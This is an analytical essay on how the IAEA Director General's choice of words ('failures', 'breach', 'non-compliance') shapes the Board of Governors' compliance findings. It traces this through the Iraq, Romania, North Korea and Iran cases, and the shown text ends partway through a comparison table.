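# How the wording of the IAEA Director General's reports works as a judgment on compliance

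## How an inspection result becomes a finding of non-compliance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that checks whether states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. When its inspectors suspect that a state has broken its commitments, the agency's Board of Governors (the Board), which consists of 35 member states, decides whether it has. The Board has no inspectors of its own and works from reports. Officials in the Secretariat, the agency's staff, draft these reports, and the Director General, who heads the Secretariat, signs and presents them. The legal documents leave the drafters a good deal of freedom in their wording, and the words they choose determine how much of the judgment a report already contains when the Board receives it.

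Governments concluded the IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, in October 1956. The agency was to spread nuclear energy and ensure, so far as it could, that its help did not further any military purpose. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 enlarged its role. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and Article III requires each of them to accept safeguards, a system of accounts, records, seals and inspections, on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Each state signs its own safeguards agreement with the agency. The model for agreements under the NPT is *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153, which the Board asked the Director General to use as the basis for negotiation. Its paragraph 19 therefore appears as Article 19 in many states' agreements. An older type of agreement, still in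 force in India, Israel and Pakistan, covers only particular plants and materials.

### "Shall" in the Statute, "may" in the agreements

Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute deals with violations in a single paragraph, which uses "shall" to make the first steps mandatory. An inspector who finds non-compliance must inform the Director General, who "shall thereupon transmit the report" to the Board. The Board must call on the state to remedy at once any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", and must report the matter to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not correct the violation within a reasonable time, the Board may, but need not, cut off assistance and ask for equipment back, and the agency may suspend the state's privileges of membership.

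Read literally, the paragraph has the Director General only pass on the inspectors' findings. It also leaves a judgment to people lower in the agency than one might expect, since the inspectors have the task of "determining whether there is compliance". Findlay (2015) points out in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* that the drafters were thinking of projects that the agency itself would assist. Only later practice extended the paragraph to all safeguards agreements.

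The standard agreement does not use the word "non-compliance" and drops most of the automatic steps. Under paragraph 18 the Board, "upon report of the Director General", may decide that an action by the state is essential and urgent for verification and call on the state to take it without delay, even while a dispute is unresolved. Paragraph 19 covers graver cases, in which the Board examines the "relevant information" that the Director General has passed to it. If it finds the agency "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material to weapons, it "may" make the reports listed in Article XII.C. It must first consider how much assurance the safeguards have given and allow the state every reasonable opportunity to offer reassurance.

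The double negative in paragraph 19 means that the Board has to find only that the agency cannot rule out diversion, not that diversion took place. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, concludes from a later review of the negotiations that the committee chose this test in the early 1970s because its members thought inspectors were unlikely ever to be able to prove diversion. Requiring proof would also have let a state avoid a finding by blocking the search for evidence. On Carlson's reading, a state that refuses to cooperate, and makes no good-faith effort to satisfy the agency in another way, gives the Board sufficient grounds for a finding of non-compliance without anyone having to show what it was hiding.

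The Director General can report an inability to verify without accusing a state of a breach. In September 1981 the Director General, Sigvard Eklund, told the Board that the Secretariat could not verify that nuclear fuel was staying in peaceful use at one reactor in India and one in Pakistan. Pakistan, for example, had begun to make its own fuel outside safeguards. Eklund made clear that he was not reporting a breach. Both governments still came under political pressure and agreed to additional measures, and the agency's annual report for 1982 recorded that verification had been restored, without naming either country. The safeguards agreements were of the older type, so paragraph 19 did not apply, but the episode shows that reporting an inability to verify can lead to political pressure on a state before the Board has decided anything.

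Lawyers disagree about how much freedom the word "may" gives the Board. Findlay sets out the view of Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA legal adviser, who argues that the safeguards agreement governs the relationship between agency and state and that the Statute does not enforce itself. She adds that some states with agreements are not IAEA members, so the Statute cannot be the basis for reporting them to the Security Council. On her reading, the Board can find a violation without reporting it there. The IAEA's legal counsel reached a similar conclusion in November 2003, during the Iran case. Carlson reads "may" as confirming that the Board can go to the Security Council on strong suspicion alone, but argues that once the Board has found non-compliance, Article XII.C requires it to report.

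Carlson and the Secretariat draw opposite conclusions from the same negotiation. Carlson relies on a 1984 review written by American participants and checked by experts from other delegations. The Secretariat cites the committee's records to argue that the negotiators wanted to give the agency greater flexibility in its conclusions and in their consequences. The official records behind the review are not public, so an outsider cannot use them to settle the disagreement. The Board's conduct favours the more flexible reading, since it found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 but did not report it to the Security Council until 2006.

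### A term that nobody has defined

The member states have never agreed on what counts as non-compliance. Governments and scholars have proposed criteria, but neither the Board nor the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all members, has tried to settle a definition. The 2001 edition of the Secretariat's *Safeguards Glossary*, which has no legal force, describes non-compliance circularly, as a state's violation of its safeguards agreement.

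Findlay uses "non-compliance" in its ordinary sense, for any breach of an agreement, however slight. In that sense a late inventory report counts, and the Statute, read literally, would require it to be reported to the Security Council. For Carlson, non-compliance means a material breach, the violation of a provision essential to the purpose of the treaty, because only a breach that serious could deserve the Security Council's attention. His inference is reasonable, but it derives the meaning of the word from the seriousness of the consequence, and somebody must still decide which breaches are essential. In daily practice, IAEA staff make that decision. David Fischer and Paul Szasz, two early authorities on safeguards whom Findlay quotes, described an informal understanding that inspectors or the Director General would screen out trivial deviations and settle them without the Board.

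The meaning of "diversion" has also been disputed. The glossary illustrates it with the undeclared removal of declared material from a safeguarded plant. Read as a definition, that example would exclude a secret plant running on uranium that the state never declared. Carlson objects that paragraph 19 covers material "required to be safeguarded", which includes material the state should have declared but did not. He concludes that diversion is any use of such material for a forbidden purpose, and that nobody has to show that the material was physically moved.

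Views differ on how much evidence a finding of non-compliance requires. Paragraph 28 of the standard agreement describes the aim of safeguards as the timely detection of diversion to nuclear weapons "or for purposes unknown", so inspectors do not have to find a bomb, which they are unlikely to do. The Secretariat's lawyers read the phrase broadly, arguing that the agency need not determine that a state is making explosives, only that it cannot account for the material. Carlson is more cautious. He argues that the usual standard in international fact-finding is the balance of probabilities, so the Board cannot infer diversion merely because the purpose is unknown. The evidence must make diversion more likely than not, and the agency must seriously investigate any reasonable explanation the state offers. Where a state has failed to declare something, however, he starts from the presumption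 that the omission may be part of a scheme of diversion, and the state has to show otherwise. Peter Jenkins, a former British governor, observed that in practice the Board has been content with evidence, "or even just grounds for suspicion".

The standard the Board applies determines what the Director General's report must say. If the Board needs a probability, the report must state one. If inability to verify is enough, the report need only describe refused visits and unanswered letters, and the Director General can give the Board the legal basis for a finding without expressing a view on what the state was doing.

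### From the inspector to the governors

A case usually begins with a small irregularity, which the glossary grades as a discrepancy or an anomaly. A discrepancy is an inconsistency in a plant's records, or between those records and what the state reported or the inspectors observed. An anomaly is an unusual condition that might result from diversion, or that prevents the agency from concluding that there was none, such as a refusal of access or a seal removed by someone other than agency staff. A discrepancy becomes an anomaly when it involves a "significant quantity" of material, a threshold that the agency fixed in the late 1970s. So the inspector is the first to choose a label, and may also settle the matter on the spot with the plant's operator or a state official. In that case, the only record may be an entry in the letter that the agency normally sends the state after an inspection.

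If the problem stays open, the inspector returns to Vienna and briefs a section head, who takes it to the division director and the Deputy Director General in charge of the Department of Safeguards. At this stage, a team for each country weighs the inspectors' results together with satellite images, open sources and intelligence from member states, and occasionally a "red team" tests the conclusion. The department may also approach the government directly. It has at times called extra access a "visit" to reduce political tension and keep the discussion between technicians.

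The Deputy Director General, a post the Statute does not mention, decides in practice whether a case is credible enough to go higher. Every month the Director General receives a signed list of discrepancies and anomalies, most of them caused by broken equipment or other technical problems. Colleagues can disagree about when to treat an item on that list as a case. In the early 1990s, the amount of nuclear material North Korea had reported differed from what inspectors first detected by 60 grams, less than the 100 grams that technically counted as a discrepancy. Olli Heinonen, then an inspector, thought the North Koreans' behaviour suspicious enough to report the difference anyway, and safeguards staff argued at length before they informed the Director General.

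The Director General has more discretion than anyone else in the chain, and can call in the state's ambassador, hand over a written note, write to a minister or fly to the capital. If the state explains itself and corrects the fault, the Director General may treat the matter as closed, and the Board may hear little or nothing of it. This protects governments from embarrassment over honest mistakes, and the agency when its first suspicion was wrong. But it can also delay reports to the Board. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, told Findlay that Mohamed ElBaradei, Director General from 1997 to 2009, sometimes suggested holding a matter back from the Board until the situation was clearer. Heinonen, who became head of the Department of Safeguards under ElBaradei, complained that such delay gave the guilty party time to fix the problem before the next inspection.

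When the Director General reports to the Board, he can do so orally or in writing. An oral report notifies the governors without committing him to a text. The Department of Safeguards drafts written reports, and the Director General shapes their content and conclusions, sometimes down to individual words. ElBaradei recalled in his memoirs that he asked an inspector and a legal adviser for "less sensational terminology" to describe forged papers about a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. Directors General have differed a good deal in how much they change the drafts, but the final text is issued in their name.

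The Board's rules of procedure limit the Director General's discretion less than their wording suggests. Under Rule 8(a) of the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, the Director General is subject to the Board's authority and control, and "shall" bring to its notice, as a matter of urgency, any fact which may require its intervention. This duty is mandatory, but the Director General must first judge whether a fact may require intervention. An early version of the rule, which the IAEA printed among the papers of its first General Conference, also required him to report on all major developments at least every two months, but the rule no longer includes this requirement. Under Rule 10, the Secretariat must prepare papers on any matter the Board submits to it, but does so "under the direction of the Director General". Under Rule 15, he also prepares the provisional agenda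 with the Board's chairman, though he must include any item that a member state requests.

*Reporting to the Board of Governors* (Hibbs 2011) concludes from these rules that the Director General largely decides whether to report anything to the Board. This is a fair description of the start of a case, but it holds less well once governors know that a problem exists. In long-running cases the Board tends to ask for a new report at each regular meeting, so the Director General cannot stay silent, though he still chooses what the report contains and how it is worded.

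After the written report and before the Board's debate, safeguards experts hold a closed technical briefing, where they take governors through the evidence and answer questions. The briefing can matter more than the debate. The Secretariat says things there that it would not put on paper and learns how strong a conclusion the governors would accept. Officials choose their spoken words as carefully as their written ones. At a briefing on Syria in February 2010, someone asked whether refusing an inspection at a declared site was a violation. The agency's legal adviser replied that a flat refusal would "not be consistent with safeguards obligations". According to a leaked American cable that Findlay cites, friendly diplomats in the room thought they heard him begin to say "violation" and stop.

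The Board of Governors acts last. It prefers consensus and votes only when it cannot reach one. In practice, it has four options. It can decline to find non-compliance and press the state for answers. It can find non-compliance but delay reporting it to the Security Council while diplomacy continues. It can report "for information purposes only", a category the Board created. Or it can report at once, expecting the Council to act. Diplomats and journalists often call reporting to the Council a "referral", but the Board does not hand over the case, and the agency continues to inspect and report. The Board also chooses its own wording, and has used "non-compliance" where the Director General had avoided the term.

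### Whether any of this is quasi-judicial

"Quasi-judicial" is a legal term for work that resembles a court's but is done outside the courts. An official or a committee establishes facts, applies a legal standard, hears the party concerned, and reaches a conclusion that changes that party's legal position. Licensing boards and disciplinary panels are examples.

The Director General's reporting has some of these features. His staff establish facts, and he applies the law to those facts whenever he writes that a state should have declared a plant under a given article of its agreement. The state also has its say, often over years of letters and meetings, although its formal right under paragraph 19 is to offer reassurance to the Board. The last element is missing, because the report by itself does not change the state's legal position. He also lacks a judge's detachment, because the Board controls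 him under Rule 8 and he negotiates with the government whose conduct he is describing. He is closer to an investigating magistrate in a continental legal system, who assembles the file and frames the matter for others to decide.

The Board has the power to decide, but it does not claim to work like a court. Its members represent governments, and they weigh alliances and the likely mood of the Security Council along with the evidence. An international commission on non-proliferation and disarmament argued in 2009 that the agency should keep essentially to technical criteria and leave the political consequences to the Council. Findlay thinks this is a mistake, because the Board is exactly where political judgments about a report should be made, and its delegations know the subject better than their colleagues in New York. If he is right, drafting the report is the only stage at which anyone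 is expected to apply the agreement to the evidence impartially. The report can be called a judgment in the limited sense of a reasoned legal opinion that binds nobody.

Hibbs argued in 2011 that the Director General could in principle declare a state in non-compliance himself, as the inspectors' duty to report non-compliance under Article XII.C implies. He also argued that governments would be less inclined to dismiss a technical verdict from the Secretariat as politically motivated. After such a declaration, the Board could do little more than confirm it or publicly reject its own inspectorate's verdict.

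### A key to the standard phrases

"Non-compliance" has no agreed definition, and Directors General have come to use a range of expressions that fall short of it to varying degrees. Only a few have a fixed meaning. "Discrepancy" and "anomaly" come from the glossary, and the phrase about being unable to verify echoes paragraph 19. "Very likely" comes from a scale that, according to Hibbs, the Department of Safeguards uses to grade its information, where it ranks above "likely", "less likely" and "unlikely". The rest have only their ordinary meaning.

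| Phrase | What it literally asserts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy | Records do not match each other or what inspectors observed | Whether there is an innocent cause |
| Anomaly | There is an unusual condition that diversion might explain, or that stops the agency from excluding it | Whether diversion took place |
| Not inconsistent with | The state's account does not contradict the agency's evidence | Whether the account is true |
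| Not able to verify that there has been no diversion | The agency cannot rule diversion out | Whether there was any, and whether the state is to blame for the doubt |
| Failure (to report, to declare) | The state omitted something that its agreement requires | Motive and gravity |
| Breach | The state broke a term of its agreement | Whether the Board will treat it as non-compliance |
| Serious concern | The speaker regards the matter as grave | Any legal consequence |
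| Very likely | The Department of Safeguards has high confidence in a conclusion | Certainty, and the legal name for what happened |
| No longer outstanding | The agency is not pursuing the question at present | Whether the state is formally back in compliance |
| Non-compliance | The state has committed the violation that Article XII.C covers | Whether the Board agrees; if it does, the Statute's "shall" applies |

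## Iraq, Romania and North Korea, 1991 to 1993: the Director General says "non-compliance"

Before 1991 no Director General had reported a state to the Board for non-compliance, and Eklund had taken care not to do so over India and Pakistan. His successor, Hans Blix, who headed the agency until 1997, reported three states in less than two years. Each time he used the Statute's term, "non-compliance", and the Board repeated it. The practice ended in 2003, when ElBaradei wrote of "breaches" by Iran instead.

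### Iraq: the Security Council moves first

Under the Statute, inspectors discover a violation, the Board judges it, and the Security Council is then informed. In Iraq's case the Council acted first, with Resolution 687 of April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War. The resolution ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and noted reports from member states that it had tried to acquire material for nuclear weapons in violation of the NPT. The Council assigned the nuclear inspections to Blix personally, not to the agency. According to Findlay, the United States in particular feared that Iraq, then a Board member, and its supporters would obstruct the Board's decisions.

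David Kay, one of the inspectors, later recalled that the IAEA's draft report on its first inspection in Iraq, in May 1991, would have affirmed that the team had seen everything and that the Iraqis had nothing. The agency never issued the report, because the second inspection uncovered significant undeclared work related to nuclear weapons.

In July Blix reported on these two inspections to the Security Council and the Board in different language. He set out "evidence" of various activities to the Council and made no judgment on compliance. He gave the Board a report with "non-compliance" in its title, in which he concluded that Iraq "has not been in compliance with its obligations under the Safeguards Agreement", above all the obligation to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. The language differed because the Council had asked him to find and remove a weapons programme, while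 the Board was responsible for the safeguards agreement that Iraq had signed with the agency.

The Board met in special session the same month and found, on the basis of Blix's report, that Iraq had not complied. Seventeen states sponsored the resolution, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Thirty-one governors voted for it, Iraq voted against, and Cuba, Nigeria and Tunisia abstained. The Board had never before found a state in non-compliance or reported one to the Council, though the Council already knew about the case. After a second report from Blix, the governors concluded in September that there was evidence of further non-compliance, but saw no need for another resolution.

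Blix did not control all the information that reached the Security Council, which had also created a Special Commission to deal with Iraq's other weapons. When inspectors discovered in August 1991 that Iraq had separated plutonium, the commission's deputy director, Robert Gallucci, told the Council without waiting for Blix's approval. He apparently suspected that Blix would be reluctant to report it, which Blix denies. A Director General can choose when to report a finding only if nobody else can take the same information directly to the Council.

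### Romania: a government reports its predecessor

In April 1992 the new government of Romania asked the agency for a special inspection, which gives inspectors access to information or places beyond those they routinely see. The government had discovered that in 1985, under Nicolae Ceaușescu, a research institute at Pitești had separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium without declaring it. The inspectors confirmed this in May.

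Blix reported to the Board orally on 16 June and submitted no written report. He told the governors that he was acting under Article XII.C, which required him to report "any non-compliance". He conceded that safeguards were not designed to detect such tiny quantities, but insisted that states still had to observe their agreements scrupulously. The next day the Board's chairman, Manuel Mondino of Argentina, said that the Board had taken note of the former regime's non-compliance and was satisfied that Romania had corrected it. The Board did not vote. It asked Blix to inform the Security Council and the General Assembly "for information purposes".

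The word "non-compliance" did not harm the Romanian government, because the blame fell on a regime that no longer existed. ElBaradei, then one of Blix's advisers, wrote in his memoirs that the government wanted the inspection to discredit Ceaușescu further. Blix also applied the Statute's term to a case involving 100 milligrams of plutonium, which suggests that he did not reserve it for grave cases.

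### North Korea: from 60 grams to a refused inspection

North Korea's case was the only one of the three that began with the agency's own inspectors and went through roughly the stages that the Statute foresees. North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 and was required to conclude a safeguards agreement with the agency within 18 months, but the agreement entered into force only in April 1992. In May North Korea submitted its initial report, a list of its nuclear material for inspectors to check. It declared a small quantity of plutonium, which it said it had separated in a single operation in 1990 from damaged fuel rods of a reactor at the Yongbyon nuclear centre.

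Separating plutonium from used fuel leaves radioactive waste, and the make-up of the two should match if they come from the same operation. Inspectors sampled both, and they did not match. This suggested that North Korea had waste it had not shown the inspectors and plutonium it had not declared. When Blix briefed the Security Council in April 1993, he compared the two to "gloves which don't match" and said there should be another pair (IAEA, 1993). The analysis also suggested that the plutonium had been separated in several operations instead of one, but it could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

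At this early stage, safeguards staff argued over the 60-gram difference, which was too small to count as a discrepancy, before they told Blix about it. Heinonen strongly suspected that there was more undeclared material, and the North Koreans had been less than forthcoming even before they concluded their agreement. Findlay places the episode in 1993, but Blix was already discussing the inconsistencies with a North Korean minister in November 1992, so the staff probably argued earlier. Blix would most likely have learned of the matter anyway because of the mismatched samples, and he did not mention the 60 grams to the Security Council. Even so, it was up to a few officials at that point whether North Korea became a case.

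The inspectors then looked for the waste, which is much harder to hide than plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but producing each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. In September 1992 two agency officials visited a building at Yongbyon that their hosts said had one storey. Satellite pictures taken during construction showed a lower floor, since hidden by landscaping. Other pictures showed a site laid out like a waste store, which somebody had covered with earth and planted with trees and shrubs.

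Blix first asked for a "visit" to the two sites, which he thought North Korea would find easier to accept than a special inspection. The agency had never before demanded a special inspection of an undeclared site. When no visit took place, he formally demanded a special inspection on 9 February 1993. North Korea replied that the sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear activities. It had already objected to the agency's use of information from another country.

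On 22 February Blix took the matter to the Board, which met in closed session and saw the satellite pictures, the first American intelligence it had been shown. North Korea's ambassador called the evidence fake. Blix told the governors that the Secretariat could not confirm that the initial report was correct and complete, but he did not yet speak of non-compliance. Brazil, China, India and Russia had opposed directing North Korea to accept a special inspection, but on 25 February the Board adopted a resolution without a vote. The resolution declared access to the sites "essential and urgent", the wording of paragraph 18 of the standard agreement, and asked Blix to report again within a month, but it did not accuse North Korea of non-compliance either.

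On 12 March North Korea announced that it was withdrawing from the NPT. Withdrawal takes effect only after three months, so Blix answered that the safeguards agreement still applied, and the Board confirmed this on 18 March, again without a vote. The next day he cabled the government that he would have no choice but to report non-compliance when the Board met twelve days later, on 31 March, unless North Korea granted access.

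### Two findings in one resolution

The IAEA kept Blix's report of 31 March confidential, but *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), sent to all member states a week later, quotes its central paragraph. Blix wrote that North Korea "continues to be in non-compliance" with its general duty to cooperate, and more specifically with the articles on urgent action, special inspections and ad hoc inspections (used to check an initial report). As a result, he wrote, the agency was "unable to verify that there has been no diversion".

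Blix's samples pointed to hidden plutonium, but he did not accuse North Korea of hiding any. He based the charge of non-compliance on its refusal of access, which its own telexes proved. This made the report hard to contest on the facts, because a governor did not have to understand isotopes or trust American satellite pictures to see that North Korea had turned the inspectors away. The Arms Control Association's *Comments and Background on IAEA Action on North Korea* (1993), issued on the day of the Board's decision, also described the case as one of refused inspections.

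On 1 April the Board adopted both parts of Blix's conclusion. The IAEA's *Resolution adopted by the Board on 1 April 1993* (1993) first finds, "based on the Report of the Director General", that North Korea is in non-compliance. It then "further finds", under Article 19, that the agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion to nuclear weapons. The Board had never before used the paragraph 19 formula in a finding. The Iraq resolution had referred only to "relevant provisions" of the safeguards agreement.

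Either finding would have allowed the Board to go to the Security Council, and Findlay supposes that the governors included both simply as a precaution. But the finding of non-compliance describes what North Korea had done, while the inability to verify explains why a refused visit mattered enough for the Council. The Board also distinguished between their legal effects, describing a report to the Council as "required" by Article XII.C but only as consistent with Article 19. In 1993, then, the governors accepted that a finding of non-compliance obliged them to report. Carlson defends this reading, which the agency's lawyers rejected ten years later.

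Twenty-eight governors voted for the resolution. China and Libya voted against it, and India, Pakistan, Syria and Vietnam abstained.

The Security Council still had to decide how to respond to the finding. It first issued a mild statement. On 11 May it adopted Resolution 825, which "called upon" North Korea to comply because China opposed a demand. In June 1993 North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT but still refused the special inspection. A year later it discharged fuel from the Yongbyon reactor in a way that frustrated verification, and Blix reported that it was "continuing to widen its non-compliance". The Board repeated his phrase in a resolution of 10 June 1994 and suspended the agency's non-medical technical assistance to North Korea. Three days later North Korea left the IAEA.

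### Why the Board did not argue about the word

In all three cases the Director General used the word "non-compliance" and the Board then used it too. Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, describes this as the Board following the Director General's lead. North Korea took the same view, more bitterly. Its atomic energy minister accused the Secretariat of having "made the Board to adopt the unjust resolution" on special inspections, in a telex of June 1993 quoted in the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993).

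Laura Rockwood, the former IAEA legal adviser, gave Findlay a different explanation. Before the Iran case, she said, the Board generally accepted that non-compliance had occurred and that the Security Council should know. Nobody had a reason to fight over the word, because it wasn't expected to change the outcome. This fits Iraq, where the Security Council had acted on the violation three months before the Board met, and Romania, whose government had reported the violation itself. It fits North Korea less well, since six governors withheld their support. But most of the Board had made up its mind before Blix used the word. In February it had declared access essential and urgent, so any further refusal would defy the Board's own decision. Blix cited that decision as one of the grounds for his report, on which the Board then based its finding.

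Blix's way of working makes it even harder to read the sequence as cause and effect. Carlson told Findlay that Blix did not interfere in drafts because he had consulted safeguards staff, governors and member states widely beforehand. If so, he would usually have known what the Board would accept before he signed. He may also have had little choice about using the word "non-compliance". According to Findlay, until 2003 people inside and outside the Secretariat widely presumed that a Director General who reported a violation had to call it that. Pierre Goldschmidt, who later headed the Department of Safeguards, argues in *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* that it is irrelevant whether the report contains the word, and gives the example of Libya a decade later. The cases under Blix cannot be used to test this claim, because he never avoided the word in a case that the Board went on to treat as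 non-compliance, and the Board never rejected it when he used it.

Blix did influence the timing and content of the accusation. In February 1993 he reported doubts about North Korea's declaration, and the Board asked for access. In March he reported non-compliance, and the Board agreed. The evidence about the plutonium had hardly changed in those five weeks. By then North Korea had defied the Board and announced its withdrawal from the NPT, which would probably have led the governors to the same finding whatever Blix had written. But Blix had withheld the term in February, warned North Korea that he would use it at the meeting the Board had set for 31 March, and confined the charge to the refusal of access.

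Governments did disagree over Blix's last major report on Iraq, in October 1997. By then the agency had found no sign that Iraq still had a secret nuclear weapons programme, and a favourable conclusion would have helped the states that wanted to lift sanctions. The United States and Britain sent their ambassadors to tell Blix to "stick to the facts" and leave conclusions about compliance to the Security Council. American officials also went through the list of unresolved questions with the head of the Iraq inspections and contested each one he wanted to close. Blix, who according to Findlay thought some of the questions on the draft list "very petty", had it shortened. He told members of the Council informally that they could declare Iraq's nuclear disarmament complete, but in the report he wrote only that there was no significant discrepancy between the agency's picture of the programme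 and Iraq's latest declaration.

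## Iran, 2003 to 2006: ElBaradei writes "breach"

In February 2003 the Board declared North Korea, which had just left the NPT, to be "further in non-compliance" and reported it to the Security Council again. Later that month Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor as Director General, flew to Tehran to ask about two nuclear plants that Iran had not told the agency about. Over the next two and a half years he sent the Board many reports on Iran but never used the word "non-compliance" in them. The Board used it in September 2005 without waiting for him to do so.

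The case became public on 14 August 2002, when an Iranian opposition group told a press conference in Washington about the plants at Natanz and Arak. Several governments had been briefing the agency on possible undeclared work in Iran since the early 1990s, but Findlay explains that the agency could act only once the allegations were specific and public. Heinonen and Carlson both told him that inspectors had picked up early signs, which ElBaradei did not think serious or convincing enough to report.

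ElBaradei began with quiet diplomacy, questioning Gholam Reza Aghazadeh, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, in September 2002. Aghazadeh agreed to an October visit, but the Iranians put it off until late February with what ElBaradei called "a long list of excuses". Goldschmidt, by then head of the Department of Safeguards, and Heinonen went with him. The Iranians admitted that Natanz was a plant for enriching uranium and that Arak would make heavy water, which some reactors use. Inspectors also confirmed that Iran had imported uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment machines process, without declaring it.

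Iran had a legal defence over Natanz, though the undeclared gas was harder to defend. It argued that it had to tell the agency about a new plant only 180 days before bringing nuclear material into it. Every other state with such an arrangement had accepted an amendment requiring notice as soon as it planned a plant, but Iran did not accept this until later in 2003.

### "Failures" and "a matter of concern"

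ElBaradei first reported on the case orally, on 17 March 2003. His first written report, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), followed on 6 June. The agency used the same title for its reports on Iran until February 2007, and the Board used it for its 2003 resolutions, so readers can tell these documents apart only by date and document number. In June ElBaradei wrote of "a number of failures by Iran to report" material, facilities and activities in time, and called this "a matter of concern". The word "failures" leaves open whether the omissions were intentional.

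American diplomats were lobbying other governors to find Iran in non-compliance at once, and they pressed ElBaradei to make this easier by using the term in his first report. He declined, telling the Board that verification was "work in progress". The governors did not adopt a resolution. Their chairman said in his summary that they shared the Director General's concern about "past failures" and urged Iran to correct them promptly.

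The Board did accept one American proposal, to publish the reports, and it released the June report on June 19. Blix's report on North Korea ten years earlier had stayed confidential. ElBaradei had to write for newspapers as well as for governors who might vote on his words.

ElBaradei reached no conclusion about compliance in the IAEA's second written report on Iran, dated 26 August, and gave Iran credit for an "increased degree of cooperation". The Board nevertheless took a harder line on 12 September. Its resolution starts from ElBaradei's "concern over failures" in June, calls it "essential and urgent" for Iran to remedy every failure the agency had identified, and sets a deadline at the end of October. The phrase "essential and urgent" comes from paragraph 18 of the standard agreement, and the Board had also used it against North Korea in February 1993. The Board found North Korea in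 non-compliance five weeks after using the phrase, but took two years to reach that finding on Iran.

The September resolution also contained the phrase "definitive conclusions", which John Bolton, the senior arms control official in the US State Department, took to be code for reporting Iran to the Security Council. According to Findlay, nobody in Vienna read it that way. Bolton also accused ElBaradei of having "heavily edited" a draft that month. Inspectors had discovered that the Iranians repainted and retiled rooms at a Kalaye Electric Company workshop just before the inspection, and Bolton claimed that ElBaradei cut many of the revealing details. Findlay replies that ElBaradei did report some of the inspectors' findings, as Bolton admits. This only partly answers Bolton, because ElBaradei could still have cut other findings, and an outsider cannot tell how much he removed without seeing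 the draft.

### The report of 10 November 2003

Iran changed its approach in October. ElBaradei returned to Tehran on the 16th, prepared, as he put it, to "confront the Iranians". Hassan Rouhani, the secretary of Iran's national security council, told him that Iran was ready to "turn over a new leaf" and disclose its past and present activities in full. Iran would also conclude an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, and act as if it were already in force. Rouhani was negotiating at the same time with France, Germany and the United Kingdom, known as the EU3. In a joint declaration with them that month, Iran promised to suspend enrichment and reprocessing (the separation of plutonium from used fuel) while talks continued. The EU3 told Iran that if it carried out its promises in full, and the Director General confirmed this, the Board should be able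 to resolve the immediate situation without going to the Security Council.

ElBaradei began using a stronger word, "breaches", in public before the next report came out. Dawn's *Tehran has violated safeguards* (2003) reports that he announced new breaches by Iran in the Spanish newspaper *El País*, and that his spokesman repeated the remark to reporters. "We reported breaches in the past", he said, and there would be new ones. But in June he had written "failures". He seems to have regarded the two words as interchangeable, at least when talking to a journalist.

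The IAEA's report of 10 November, GOV/2003/75, was one of the longest the Secretariat had ever compiled on a violation, with ten pages of text, a 14-page technical chronology, a list of locations and a map. ElBaradei reported "a number of additional failures" and concluded that Iran had concealed many aspects of its nuclear activities. He wrote that this had resulted in "breaches of its obligation to comply with the provisions of its Safeguards Agreement". In a passage that the Arms Control Association's *Iran Slapped for Clandestine Nuclear Activities* reproduces, he acknowledged that the materials would need further processing before use in weapons, but wrote that the number of failures had "given rise to serious concerns".

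This report was much graver than the June one, which had used "failure" to describe individual omissions. "Breach" and "concealed" together described a policy. In ordinary English, breaching an obligation to comply means not complying, so ElBaradei had reported non-compliance without using the word.

He also wrote that there was "no evidence" to date that the undeclared material and activities "were related to a nuclear weapons programme". In the next sentence he warned that, because of Iran's pattern of concealment, the agency would need some time before it could conclude that Iran's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful. The press and the American government concentrated on the first sentence.

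Kenneth Brill, the US governor, had instructions to read the Board a statement accusing the agency of "dismissing important facts that have been disclosed by its own investigation". He added that the damage to the Secretariat's credibility would take time to overcome. ElBaradei answered that the agency's reputation had risen since the Iraq war "because of our objectivity". His inspectors had found no revived nuclear programme in Iraq before the American invasion in March 2003, and the invading forces had not found one since.

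According to Carlson, ElBaradei used "evidence" to mean "proof". Read that way, the sentence was accurate, because nobody had yet shown a link between the hidden work and a weapon. But ElBaradei, a lawyer writing for a divided Board, should have seen that others would read it as an acquittal. Findlay calls it technically true, tone deaf and unnecessary. It was also legally unnecessary, since a finding of non-compliance does not depend on a weapons programme.

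The two sides also disagreed about what concealment proves. At an NPT review conference in May 2005, the American diplomat Jackie Sanders listed activities that, in Washington's view, would point to an intention to make nuclear weapons. They included building enrichment plants with no clear economic purpose, breaking safeguards without cooperating to put matters right, and using deception to hide nuclear work. On this view Iran's secrecy was evidence, and ElBaradei's sentence was false. Spies (2007), in *Iran and The Limits of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, answers that a state could do everything on the list without seeking a bomb, because it may want the prestige of an advanced technology or fuel for naval reactors. ElBaradei's position was closer to that of Spies. He treated the concealment as a reason to investigate for longer before he cleared Iran, and said nothing about what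 it implied.

### What the Board took over

The IAEA Board adopted resolution GOV/2003/81 on 26 November 2003, after what DW's *U.N. Nuclear Watchdog Set to Rebuke Iran* (2003) called a week of wrangling between American and European diplomats. Iran Watch's *Proposal for a Resolution on the Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2003), dated two days before the vote, already has the opening recitals that the Board adopted. The vote was unanimous, according to VOA, the American state broadcaster. The resolution's main phrases closely match ElBaradei's.

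| Subject | ElBaradei, 10 November 2003 | The Board, 26 November 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | "a number of additional failures" | "past failures" |
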